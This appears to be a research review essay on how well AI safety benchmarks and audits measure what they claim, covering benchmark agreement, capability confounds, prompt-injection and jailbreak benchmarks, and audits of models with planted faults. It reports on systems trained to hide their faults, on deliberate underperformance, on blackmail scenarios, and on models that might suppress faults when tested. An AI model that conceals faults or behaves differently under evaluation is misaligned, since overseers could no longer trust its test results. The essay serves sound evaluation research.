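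*Geometry-Lite* (2026) tests the effect of leaving out a whole safety benchmark. It compares probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations to separate safe from unsafe content. It measures them by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe example higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One probe fits the best boundary between the two classes at each layer of the language model. Another uses only the difference between the classes' average activations.

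The fitted boundary did better than the other probe when the same seven benchmarks supplied both training and test examples. When the researchers trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, both probes averaged an AUC of 0.889. The fitted boundary was slightly ahead on BeaverTails (0.767 to 0.733) and well behind on ToxicChat (0.799 to 0.877). Someone choosing a probe based on a random split would have picked the fitted boundary for an advantage that largely disappears on new benchmarks.

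Capability questions show a similar drop. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, used results from HELM, a large public collection of mostly capability benchmarks. Their formula gives each system several latent abilities and uses a question's text to estimate which of those abilities the question requires. They fitted it to 80% of the questions in one of 11 scenarios, such as mathematics or factual recall, then predicted results on the remaining 20% and on the other ten scenarios.

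Within a scenario, the formula predicted well which systems would answer a given question and which questions a given system would answer. Across scenarios, it still ranked systems to some extent, depending on the pair of scenarios, but its ranking of questions for a given system was much closer to chance. These near-chance figures are the 90th percentile of the AUC values, so nine systems in ten did no better.

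This difference makes sense, because a strong system tends to be strong everywhere, while the features that make a mathematics question hard don't make a factual one hard. The result is discouraging for safety evaluation, because predicting which new requests will get past an assistant requires ranking requests, and that is the ranking that carried over badly.

### Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

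Psychologists have a related check for tests meant to measure the same thing. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed that two measures of one concept should agree strongly (*convergent validity*) and that measures of different concepts should agree less (*discriminant validity*). They also warned that two tests may agree because they use the same method, such as multiple choice.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capability. They tested 53 chat systems from 31 families on the benchmarks and gave each benchmark one of 11 labels. Four labels were for capability (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven were for safety, including refusal, over-refusal, bias and privacy. They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because nearly all systems scored alike and four because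 answer formatting distorted the rankings.

For every pair of the remaining benchmarks, they computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the systems in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed consistently, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content), many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. A system that looks strict on one refusal benchmark may therefore look lax on another.

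Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Scores on those labelled "reasoning" agreed with scores on those labelled "knowledge" about as well as with one another. The data therefore give little reason to treat the two as separate abilities, and only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities.

Rankings discard the answers to individual items, so Desai and colleagues also compared two measurement models on each pair of benchmarks. Both are item response models that assume all items discriminate equally. One gives each system a single trait for both benchmarks, and the other gives it a separate trait for each. The researchers hid 20% of the individual results, fitted both models to the rest, and measured how much the second trait improved predictions of the hidden results.

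| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from a second trait |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| One for reasoning, one for knowledge | 0.011 |
| One for ethics, one for capability | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Two for refusal | 0.021 |
| One for refusal, one for over-refusal | 0.062 |

The second trait helped nearly three times as much for safety benchmarks that share a label as for capability benchmarks that share one. This test uses a random split, but it avoids the problem in the three-benchmark example because the researchers compared two structures on the same hidden results. But it shows only which structure describes these benchmarks better. A third benchmark with the same label might need another trait.

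The largest gain, 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal, is compatible with the single strictness factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. In this formula, a higher level of a trait can only raise the chance of passing, so two benchmarks that measure the same trait in opposite directions will appear to need two traits.

Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format raised the correlation between two benchmarks at least as much as a shared label did. With three formats, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and a shared label no longer raised the correlation. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with the refusal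 benchmarks graded by a language model. Similarly, rankings for gender bias and racial bias within one benchmark agreed better than rankings for gender bias across two benchmarks.

### A bias benchmark that behaves like a reasoning benchmark

Desai and colleagues tested individual benchmarks by comparing how strongly each correlated, on average and ignoring signs, with benchmarks under its own label and with those under another label. They suspected that BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, belonged with reasoning benchmarks because an earlier factor analysis had grouped it with them. On average, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

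A system might get a BBQ question wrong because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly about what the passage supports. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The passage doesn't say, so a system that answers "John" might be making either mistake. But in the same data, reasoning was hard to tell apart from knowledge, and the researchers didn't remove general ability from the correlations. It would be safer to conclude that BBQ accuracy rises with general capability than with reasoning in particular.

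Developers often report accuracy on BBQ as the only bias result for a new commercial system, but a more capable system could score higher without being any less biased. Differences in capability could also affect BBQ results in other studies. For example, some of the drop in BBQ scores that Gringras found under map-reduce may reflect weaker reasoning.

DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, was more closely related to knowledge than to bias. It has systems predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from attributes such as education, race and gender, and penalises predictions that differ between groups, so a system that knows more about actual income inequality may score worse. OR-Bench, by contrast, was far more closely related to the other over-refusal benchmark results than to any capability label tested, so the method doesn't link every benchmark to capability.

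The results were similar for systems released before and after October 2024. But the researchers chose the labels themselves, partly because benchmark designers are often vague about what they mean to measure. They also included only single-message tasks, so agreement might differ for conversations or agents.

### Why disagreement doesn't identify the faulty benchmark

Suppose two refusal benchmarks rank the same ten assistants in nearly opposite orders. The correlation between the rankings would be the same whichever benchmark was at fault, so evaluators can't use it to choose between them. A third benchmark that agrees with the first may not settle the question, since the two might agree only because the same language model grades them.

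Both benchmarks could also be right. One might contain requests for weapon designs and the other requests for insults, and developers may restrict these to different degrees. The parts of a combined score don't have to agree. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs of health that need not rise and fall together. They don't interpret weak agreement among safety benchmarks as evidence of poor construction.

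The disagreement shows that the shared label is too broad for a single number. An evaluator who reports "refusal: 92%" from one benchmark can't assume that another refusal benchmark would have led to the same conclusion.

The pattern of disagreement between rankings can help narrow down its cause. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares rankings on an existing safety benchmark with rankings on newly written items from the same domain. It suggests that disagreement confined to certain concepts points to a fault in the benchmark, while disagreement spread evenly across concepts points to weaknesses in particular systems. This is a reasonable place to start, but other causes can produce the same patterns. If a developer trained on the public items, its system would rank lower on the new items across all concepts, and the even spread would partly reflect that leak. To find the cause, somebody usually has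 to read the questions and answers, as Desai and colleagues did for BBQ.

### Safety scores that follow capability

If several safety benchmarks mainly measure capability, their scores will correlate, and a suite will accurately predict each benchmark's scores from the others. The suite could then pass a leave-one-benchmark-out test while measuring very little about safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were the first to study systematically how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They combined ordinary capability benchmarks into one score for each of several dozen language models, then computed its rank correlation with various safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high. MT-Bench, which researchers were using to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with the capability score, whereas capability benchmarks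 had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. They call presenting general capability gains as progress on safety "safetywashing". They also point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good, since a benchmark of pure noise would have one too.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the question for AI agents. They ran up to 22 systems released in 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks. In R-Judge, a system reads records of agents' actions and labels each as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five systems had results on AgentDojo, so most of the comparisons use the other three benchmarks.

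R-Judge has a fault that needs no comparison with other benchmarks. Its main score is F1, which combines *precision*, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with *recall*, another name for sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labels every record "unsafe" finds all the unsafe ones, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals π, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, 301 of 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and F1 is 0.690.

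Five of the 21 systems with valid results scored below this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Another system, o3-mini, recognised 97% of the safe records but missed many unsafe ones, and its F1 was 0.702, barely above the constant answer's. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids the problem because a constant answer always gets 0.5. Testing a suite on a trivial program that always gives the same answer takes almost no effort and can expose a bad scoring rule before evaluators collect any held-out data.

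The choice of score also affects how strongly R-Judge correlates with capability. Wang and colleagues computed rank correlations with MMLU and GPQA Diamond for 20 systems.

| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity (safe records recognised) | 0.16 | 0.07 |

All three rows are calculated from the same answers, so whether R-Judge appears to measure capability depends on which row is used. It also depends on the number of systems. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 on the first nine systems but 0.16 on all 20.

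The three main benchmarks ranked the systems very differently, and a different system came first on each. Scores in the next table run from 0 to 1, and higher means safer.

| System | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the worst R-Judge specificity of the 18 systems that completed all three. Part of its AgentHarm score may reflect incompetence, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. On InjecAgent, only 116 of its 300 outputs were valid. Its score there is 0.12 if the invalid outputs count as successful attacks and 0.74 if they count as safe.

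Sampling error in the items is unlikely to explain the different rankings. When Wang and colleagues randomly split each of these three benchmarks in half, the two halves ranked the systems almost identically. High consistency within a benchmark therefore doesn't mean that it can substitute for another.

### Held-out behaviour and low power

Wang and colleagues then checked whether the safety scores predicted anything outside the four benchmarks. They measured whether systems succeeded at customer-service tasks, avoided blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, and refused harmful requests under three published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a system's safeguards). They adjusted the correlations for a capability score based on MMLU and GPQA Diamond.

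AgentHarm scores had an adjusted correlation of 0.72 with refusal under jailbreaks (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97, allowing for similarities between systems from the same developer). Both measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so this is evidence of convergent validity. It doesn't show that AgentHarm measures safety more generally, and the correlation between AgentHarm scores and avoiding blackmail and leaking was only 0.13.

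None of the other adjusted correlations was statistically significant, but the tests could easily have missed real relationships. With about 20 systems, their power to detect a true correlation of 0.4 was about 0.35, so they would miss it roughly two times in three. With 18 systems, a true correlation would have to be about 0.62 to be detected 80% of the time. Detecting a correlation of 0.4 that often would require about 47 independent systems, and more in practice because systems from the same developer resemble one another. Adding items to the benchmarks wouldn't help much, because the main limit is the number of systems.

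An earlier result shows how easily small samples can mislead. On the first seven systems, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, suggesting a trade-off between two kinds of safety. On 18 systems, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The researchers call the whole analysis exploratory because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

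### How a wrong structure can predict well

Held-out prediction and factor analysis can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a public leaderboard to test whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or work with software tools, measure something that the other eight capability benchmarks don't. His main data covered 96 configurations (each one AI system at one reasoning-effort setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

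He tested the structure with a standard rule for choosing the number of factors, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than expected in random data of the same size. With each of the 12 benchmarks contributing one unit of variance, the first factor accounted for 9.53 units. The second accounted for 0.91, well below the 1.57 the rule required. By this rule, the benchmarks measure one thing, and the economic ones have no factor of their own.

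For the predictive test, Zhu left out each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A single index, the simple average of those 11, explained 77% of the variance. Three factors, which he re-estimated without the benchmark and systems he was predicting, explained 81%. The factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), and the improvement was statistically significant for three of the four benchmarks. The three-factor structure therefore predicted better than the single index, even though the first test had rejected it.

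Zhu attributes the conflict to the different standards of the two tests. A second factor has to be large to pass the structural test, particularly with 96 configurations, but even a small one can improve predictions. But his result depends on the prediction method. Three factors did better with linear methods and worse with methods based on decision trees, which fitted less well overall. The factors also helped with most of the eight other benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure something special. Because he left out one economic benchmark at a time, the other three could help predict it.

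Neither test identifies the true structure. Suppose that strictness about weapons and strictness about cyberattacks are separate traits that correlate at 0.9 in the calibration set because most developers tighten both together. Evaluators who assume one trait can predict 81% of the variance in the second from the first, with a typical error of 0.44 standard deviations.

Then a developer releases an assistant for security researchers. Its strictness is one standard deviation above average on weapons and one below on cyberattacks. The evaluators predict a cyberattack score 0.9 standard deviations above average, so they are wrong by 1.9, more than four times their typical error. Their structure was wrong from the start, but it had predicted well because the two traits were closely correlated across the calibration systems.

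A high predictive score should also be compared with a baseline. In Zhu's data, release date and scale alone explained 46% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, since newer systems do better on nearly everything. Evaluators of a safety suite could check how well capability or release date alone predicts a held-out safety benchmark. If the suite predicts it no better, its safety scores add nothing to the prediction.

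### New developers and later systems

Holding out one developer's systems tests for differences between families of systems, such as the differences in grader error rates that Fiedler found. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) did this for capability benchmarks, predicting GPQA Diamond scores from SWE-bench Verified scores while leaving out each of four developers in turn. The average error was 9.2 percentage points, ranging from 6.5 for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic. The five best coding systems in his data were within 9.1 points of each other on GPQA Diamond, so the predictions could hardly have ranked them.

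This is weak evidence because it covers four developers and two benchmarks, and most of the scores come from the developers themselves. Amin also reports that five later releases fell within his 95% prediction interval, but that interval extends 16 points either way, so a release would be unlikely to fall outside it.

The agent-safety results suggest that developers also differ in safety. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in systems' ranks on avoiding blackmail and leaking, and more than half on refusal under jailbreaks. A suite calibrated on other developers' systems could not estimate the developer's contribution for a new developer. Removing a single developer could move the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm from 0.02 to as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39.

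Predicting how later systems will perform is closest to what evaluators have to do, and researchers can practise it on old data. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) does this with capability benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. It tests whether the way a system solves easy tasks predicts how well it will do on hard ones. The researchers grouped systems by the half-year in which they were released. They calibrated each method on systems from one half-year, using tasks that all the best of those systems had solved, and then predicted the ability of the next half-year's systems on the remaining tasks.

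The best method had a language model compare two systems' solutions to the same task. Its average squared error was 0.26 for systems from late 2025 and early 2026, compared with 1.37 when assuming that each new system was as able as the average earlier one.

The same method failed badly in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared (language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). In mathematics, its error was 0.24 for three new systems of the older kind and 6.20 for five reasoning models. It placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low on the item-response scale, and underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it. If the items have a discrimination of 1, a system forecast to solve half the tasks would actually solve 89% to 95% of them.

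Removing the reasoning text before the comparison reduced the error to 3.37, though with so few systems the reduction could be chance. Greater ability alone doesn't seem to have caused the error, because in the main tests the method's error didn't grow as new systems moved further beyond the best earlier ones. The more likely explanation is that reasoning models changed how a system's written solutions relate to its ability, and a calibration set of older systems contained no sign of this change.

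Results also varied in periods of smaller change. Across mathematics and science, the method failed to beat the simple average in four of ten tests. It did consistently well in coding and cybersecurity, but those tests start in late 2025, after reasoning models had arrived. Its good record in cybersecurity, the most safety-relevant of the four subjects, therefore does not cover a change that large.

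Evaluators could run the same rehearsal on a safety suite by calibrating it on systems from before 2025 and predicting the refusal rates of the first reasoning models. If the predictions failed, they would know that the suite's structure doesn't hold up under a change in training methods. Success would be less informative, because the next change may affect something else, and evaluators can't hold out systems that don't exist yet.

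## Testing a suite on systems with known faults

Evaluators can also test a suite on a system in which someone has planted a known fault. Researchers usually plant the fault by training a language model further on examples or descriptions of the faulty behaviour. They often call the result a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

Someone outside the evaluation team prepares several systems with planted faults and several clean systems that had similar extra training but no fault. If the clean systems lacked this training, the suite might detect signs of retraining instead of the fault. The evaluators run the suite on all the systems as they would on any new release, with the usual pass mark, and record their verdicts before they learn which systems are which. The share of faulty systems that they fail is the sensitivity of the whole evaluation,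 and the share of clean systems that they fail is its false alarm rate.

Both counts are necessary, because a suite that fails every system has perfect sensitivity but can't distinguish faulty systems from sound ones. The whole evaluation can also be far less sensitive than its grader, since even a perfect grader can't flag a fault that the prompts never bring out.

A disagreement between two refusal benchmarks doesn't show which one is wrong, but a planted fault can show that a suite has missed something. If someone plants a fault that makes a system invent citations, and confirms that it does, a suite that passes the system has missed the fault. The confirmation should use different prompts and a different grader from the suite's. Otherwise, a fault that the suite's grader can't detect would look like one that was never successfully planted.

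### What a pass is worth

Suppose a suite catches all 20 planted cases. If its true sensitivity is s, the chance of this is s²⁰, which equals 5% when s is about 0.86. The lower bound on sensitivity at 95% confidence is therefore about 86%. Raising the bound to 95% would take 59 detections without a miss, and raising it to 99% would take 299.

The bound applies only to faults like those planted, and it treats the 20 cases as independent. If those cases contain only five different faults, each planted in four ways, and the suite's results for the same fault always agree, the 20 results amount to only five independent detections out of five. The lower bound for a new fault of the same general kind is then 55%.

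Suppose the evaluators think, before testing a new system, that it has a 10% chance of a serious fault. If the suite has sensitivity s and false alarm rate f, then

P(fault, given a pass) = 0.1(1 − s) / (0.1(1 − s) + 0.9(1 − f))

| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Chance of a fault after a pass | Chance of a fault after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 86% | 5% | 1.6% | 66% |
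| 99% | 5% | 0.1% | 69% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.1% | 92% |

At a sensitivity of 60%, a pass only about halves the chance of a fault. At 99%, a pass reduces the chance to roughly 1 in 850. The false alarm rate matters little when interpreting a pass but a lot when interpreting a fail.

Sensitivity also depends on how often the fault appears. If a suite has 100 relevant prompts and a single bad response fails a system, even a perfect grader will catch a fault that appears in 1% of responses only 63% of the time. For a fault that appears in 0.1% of responses, this falls to about 10%. A suite that catches every system with a frequent planted fault may therefore miss most systems with a rare one.

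### Checks that a measurement has to pass

Testing a grader on even a small set of known cases can prevent a serious mistake. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why training a language model on narrow bad advice, such as reckless financial tips, can make it endorse crime or cruelty when answering unrelated questions. Blocking a particular pattern in the model's activations during training reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but a grader that couldn't recognise misaligned answers would also have reported zero.

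Nadaf therefore required the measurement to pass three checks. The grader scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

| Check | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | A known bad answer scores near the bottom for alignment but stays coherent, and a known good one scores near the top | Alignment of 0 and 95, coherence of 85 and 98 |
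| Published faulty system | At least 15% of its answers count as misaligned, or the study stops before spending more on training | 24.0%, and 27.9% when scored again later |
| Untouched system | It produces no misaligned answers | 0 of 400 |

One method of extracting scores would have kept only the first digit, turning a coherence score of 85 into 8. Every answer would then have failed the coherence requirement, so every system would have appeared perfectly aligned, with no error message. Nadaf noticed this before scoring began, but testing the faulty system would also have exposed the error, because that system would have scored zero when it had to reach 15%.

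The checks can miss smaller errors. More than four fifths of the alignment scores for one set of faulty systems were either 20 or 30, at the threshold, so a slightly stricter or more lenient grader could give a very different misalignment rate. The grader also failed to reproduce other researchers' earlier finding that training on insecure code caused much more misalignment than training on the same code presented as teaching material. With Nadaf's grader, the misalignment rates were 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for the teaching version. Nadaf therefore uses the grader only for large effects, and acknowledges choosing the test questions with the same grader, so the questions may leave out kinds of misalignment that it misses.

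### Detection rates in blind audits

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditors on a much larger set of faults. They planted 14 in Llama 3.3 70B, from constant flattery to a hidden preference for one country's interests. Planting each fault in four ways gave them 56 systems, and they trained each one not to admit its fault. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each system and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted fault.

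The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has another language model write many varied prompts. When given the results of Petri, an automated auditor that ran 106 prepared scenarios, it succeeded in 30.9% of runs, slightly fewer than with conversation alone.

These averages conceal large differences between faults, as two examples show.

| Planted fault | Conversation alone | With Petri results |
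|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 |

The researchers' choice of which faults to plant therefore affects which method looks better, just as the choice of benchmarks in a suite affects its average score. A single sensitivity figure reflects a particular mix of faults.

Every system in the main experiments had a planted fault, and the agent knew this, so the results can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate. The agent was also allowed ten guesses, which is generous. An auditor who knew the list of 14 faults could name ten of them every time and succeed in 71% of runs without asking a question. The agent didn't have the list, but common faults are easy to guess.

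In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an agent audit eight harmful and five harmless systems 20 times each and give each one a risk score. The agent had more access than most evaluators get, since it could inspect the training data and question the system as it was before fine-tuning. With the best of nine sets of tools, it detected 56.2% of harmful cases at a false alarm rate of 1%.

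That 1% false alarm rate comes from a single audit out of 100. If the researchers had set the threshold high enough to avoid that false alarm, the detection rate would have been 6.2%. The 100 audits covered only five systems. Even if none of the five had caused a false alarm, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmless systems that cause one would be 45%.

"Harmless" meant only that nobody had intended harm. Ordinary training can accidentally weaken a system's safeguards, and Egler and colleagues attribute some of the false alarms to real weaknesses that the agent found. The right answer is therefore less certain for a clean system than for one with a planted fault.

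People have also done blind audits on a smaller scale. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a system's hidden objective. With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. In another exercise, auditors who could see only the systems' responses couldn't reliably identify which systems were deliberately underperforming.

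The 58.0% and 56.2% rates aren't comparable, because one measures how often an agent names a fault and the other how often it gives a high risk score. Both studies also tested agents that could follow up on suspicious answers. A fixed suite of benchmarks can't do this, so neither result estimates a suite's sensitivity.

### Planted cases as another narrow calibration set

The main objection to planted faults is that they form another narrow calibration set. Evaluators who measure a suite's sensitivity on planted faults and apply it to naturally occurring ones assume that the suite detects both at the same rate. Evaluators make a similar assumption when they reuse a grader's error rates for a new system.

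Suppose a system has a 10% prior chance of a fault, split evenly between faults like those planted, which the suite catches 99% of the time, and different faults, which it catches 20% of the time. If the false alarm rate is 5%, a system that passes still has a 4.5% chance of a fault, about the same as if the suite caught 60% of both kinds. The evaluators know only the 99% figure, so they would estimate the chance at 0.1%.

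There is good evidence that sensitivity can change even when the fault stays the same. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in two small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that systems with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then measured how well four tools revealed the quirks from the systems' activations.

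With one tool, a language model trained to describe another model's activations, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. For systems that had instead learned the quirk from the answers of another planted case, the average was 16.3%. Which training method made a quirk easiest to detect depended on the quirk, the tool and the underlying language model. Chance in training doesn't seem to explain the differences, because the results changed little when the researchers retrained the cake-baking systems with the data in a different order.

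This study used tiny language models, trivial quirks and tools that read activations, so it can't show how much a behavioural suite's sensitivity would vary. But the *AuditBench* agents, which mostly relied on conversation, had a similar problem. Averaged over tools, they succeeded in 51.3% of runs on systems trained with the easiest method and 22.2% on those trained with the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't match how strongly the systems showed their faults, so weaker faults may explain some of the gap.

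### What makes a planted case realistic

Training can damage a system in ways that make it a poor substitute for a real product. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three requirements for a planted case:

- It shows the fault when it should, and rarely otherwise.
- It keeps the original system's knowledge and conversational ability.
- Its written reasoning and activations look like the original's on ordinary prompts.

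All 11 earlier projects in the paper's review measured how often the fault appeared. Six also measured the systems' knowledge or the naturalness of their reasoning or activations, but none fully measured general conversational ability. In one published collection, the systems' written reasoning scored only 46.7% for naturalness, where 100% means a grader couldn't tell it from the original system's.

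Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' gender, age or race in a language model that answered medical questions, and had an agent audit 163 versions. Detection was related to how well a version kept its original abilities, but the direction varied. A tool that reads activations revealed less about the gender bias in versions with better conversational ability (a correlation of −0.40), but more about the race bias in versions with better medical accuracy (0.49). Evaluators therefore can't assume that a planted fault is always easier to detect when planting it has damaged the model's other abilities, or correct for the damage with a fixed factor.

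These are correlations, and the 163 versions contain only three biases in one language model. Wang and colleagues also warn that researchers could optimise planted cases for these measurements without making them more realistic. Using the original system as the standard is also a problem, because a fault that arises naturally over the whole course of training may change other behaviour too, so a realistic faulty system need not resemble a healthy one.

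Researchers also disagree about how to produce realistic cases. Some earlier work recommended mixing ordinary data into the training because it made the planted behaviour harder to read from a system's activations. Szablewski and colleagues compared versions trained with and without such data in eight cases, and found that mixing made the planted behaviour harder to detect in two, easier in two and about as hard in the other four. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data without another reason to do so, because traces of its style appeared in the systems' reasoning.

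They prefer to average the planted system's weights with the original's. In one example, an average that was 80% planted system showed the bias about as often as before but was more like the original in other respects. At 60% or less, the bias became too weak for their purposes. Those weaker versions might be useful to evaluators, because running a suite on several strengths of the same fault would show roughly how weak a fault the suite can detect.

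### Varying the training and withholding faults

Evaluators can reduce the problem by varying how they plant faults and by keeping some faults from the people who design the suite. Szablewski et al. and Sheshadri et al. both recommend testing on systems made with many different training methods. This is a kind of held-out test, in which evaluators tune the suite on some methods and check whether its sensitivity carries over to the others.

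In *AuditBench*, the best tool succeeded in 82.6% to 86.6% of runs on systems that had learned their fault from documents describing it. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations, no tool beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluator who tested only the document-trained systems would have wrongly expected a large benefit elsewhere. It is therefore safer to report sensitivity for each training method, and to use the lowest figure when it isn't clear which method's faults a real one would resemble.

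Withholding faults prevents designers from tuning prompts and grading rules to the cases they will be tested on. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 systems with 6 of the 14 faults, so the other 8 are a fairer test. The success rates above are averages over all 14. An outside organisation could keep a secret collection of planted cases for the same purpose, but it would have to replace them regularly, because designers who learn which faults they missed can adjust the suite to catch those in particular.

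Even a varied, secret collection includes only faults that somebody thought of and knew how to plant. Researchers also have no representative sample of natural faults to compare it with. They could add natural faults that developers discovered after release, such as the calculator hacking in ChatGPT, but a suite may be more sensitive to these than to faults that nobody has found.

Planted tests can also give auditors help they wouldn't have in practice. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results by comparing each planted case with the system it came from, but many real systems have no clean original.

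Finally, the systems with planted faults in these studies generally don't adapt to the evaluation. A more capable system might recognise the test and suppress its fault, or show it only in situations that evaluators can't reproduce. Researchers could plant that behaviour too, but they would have to choose which signs of a test the system responds to. A system that developed the behaviour on its own might respond to different signs.
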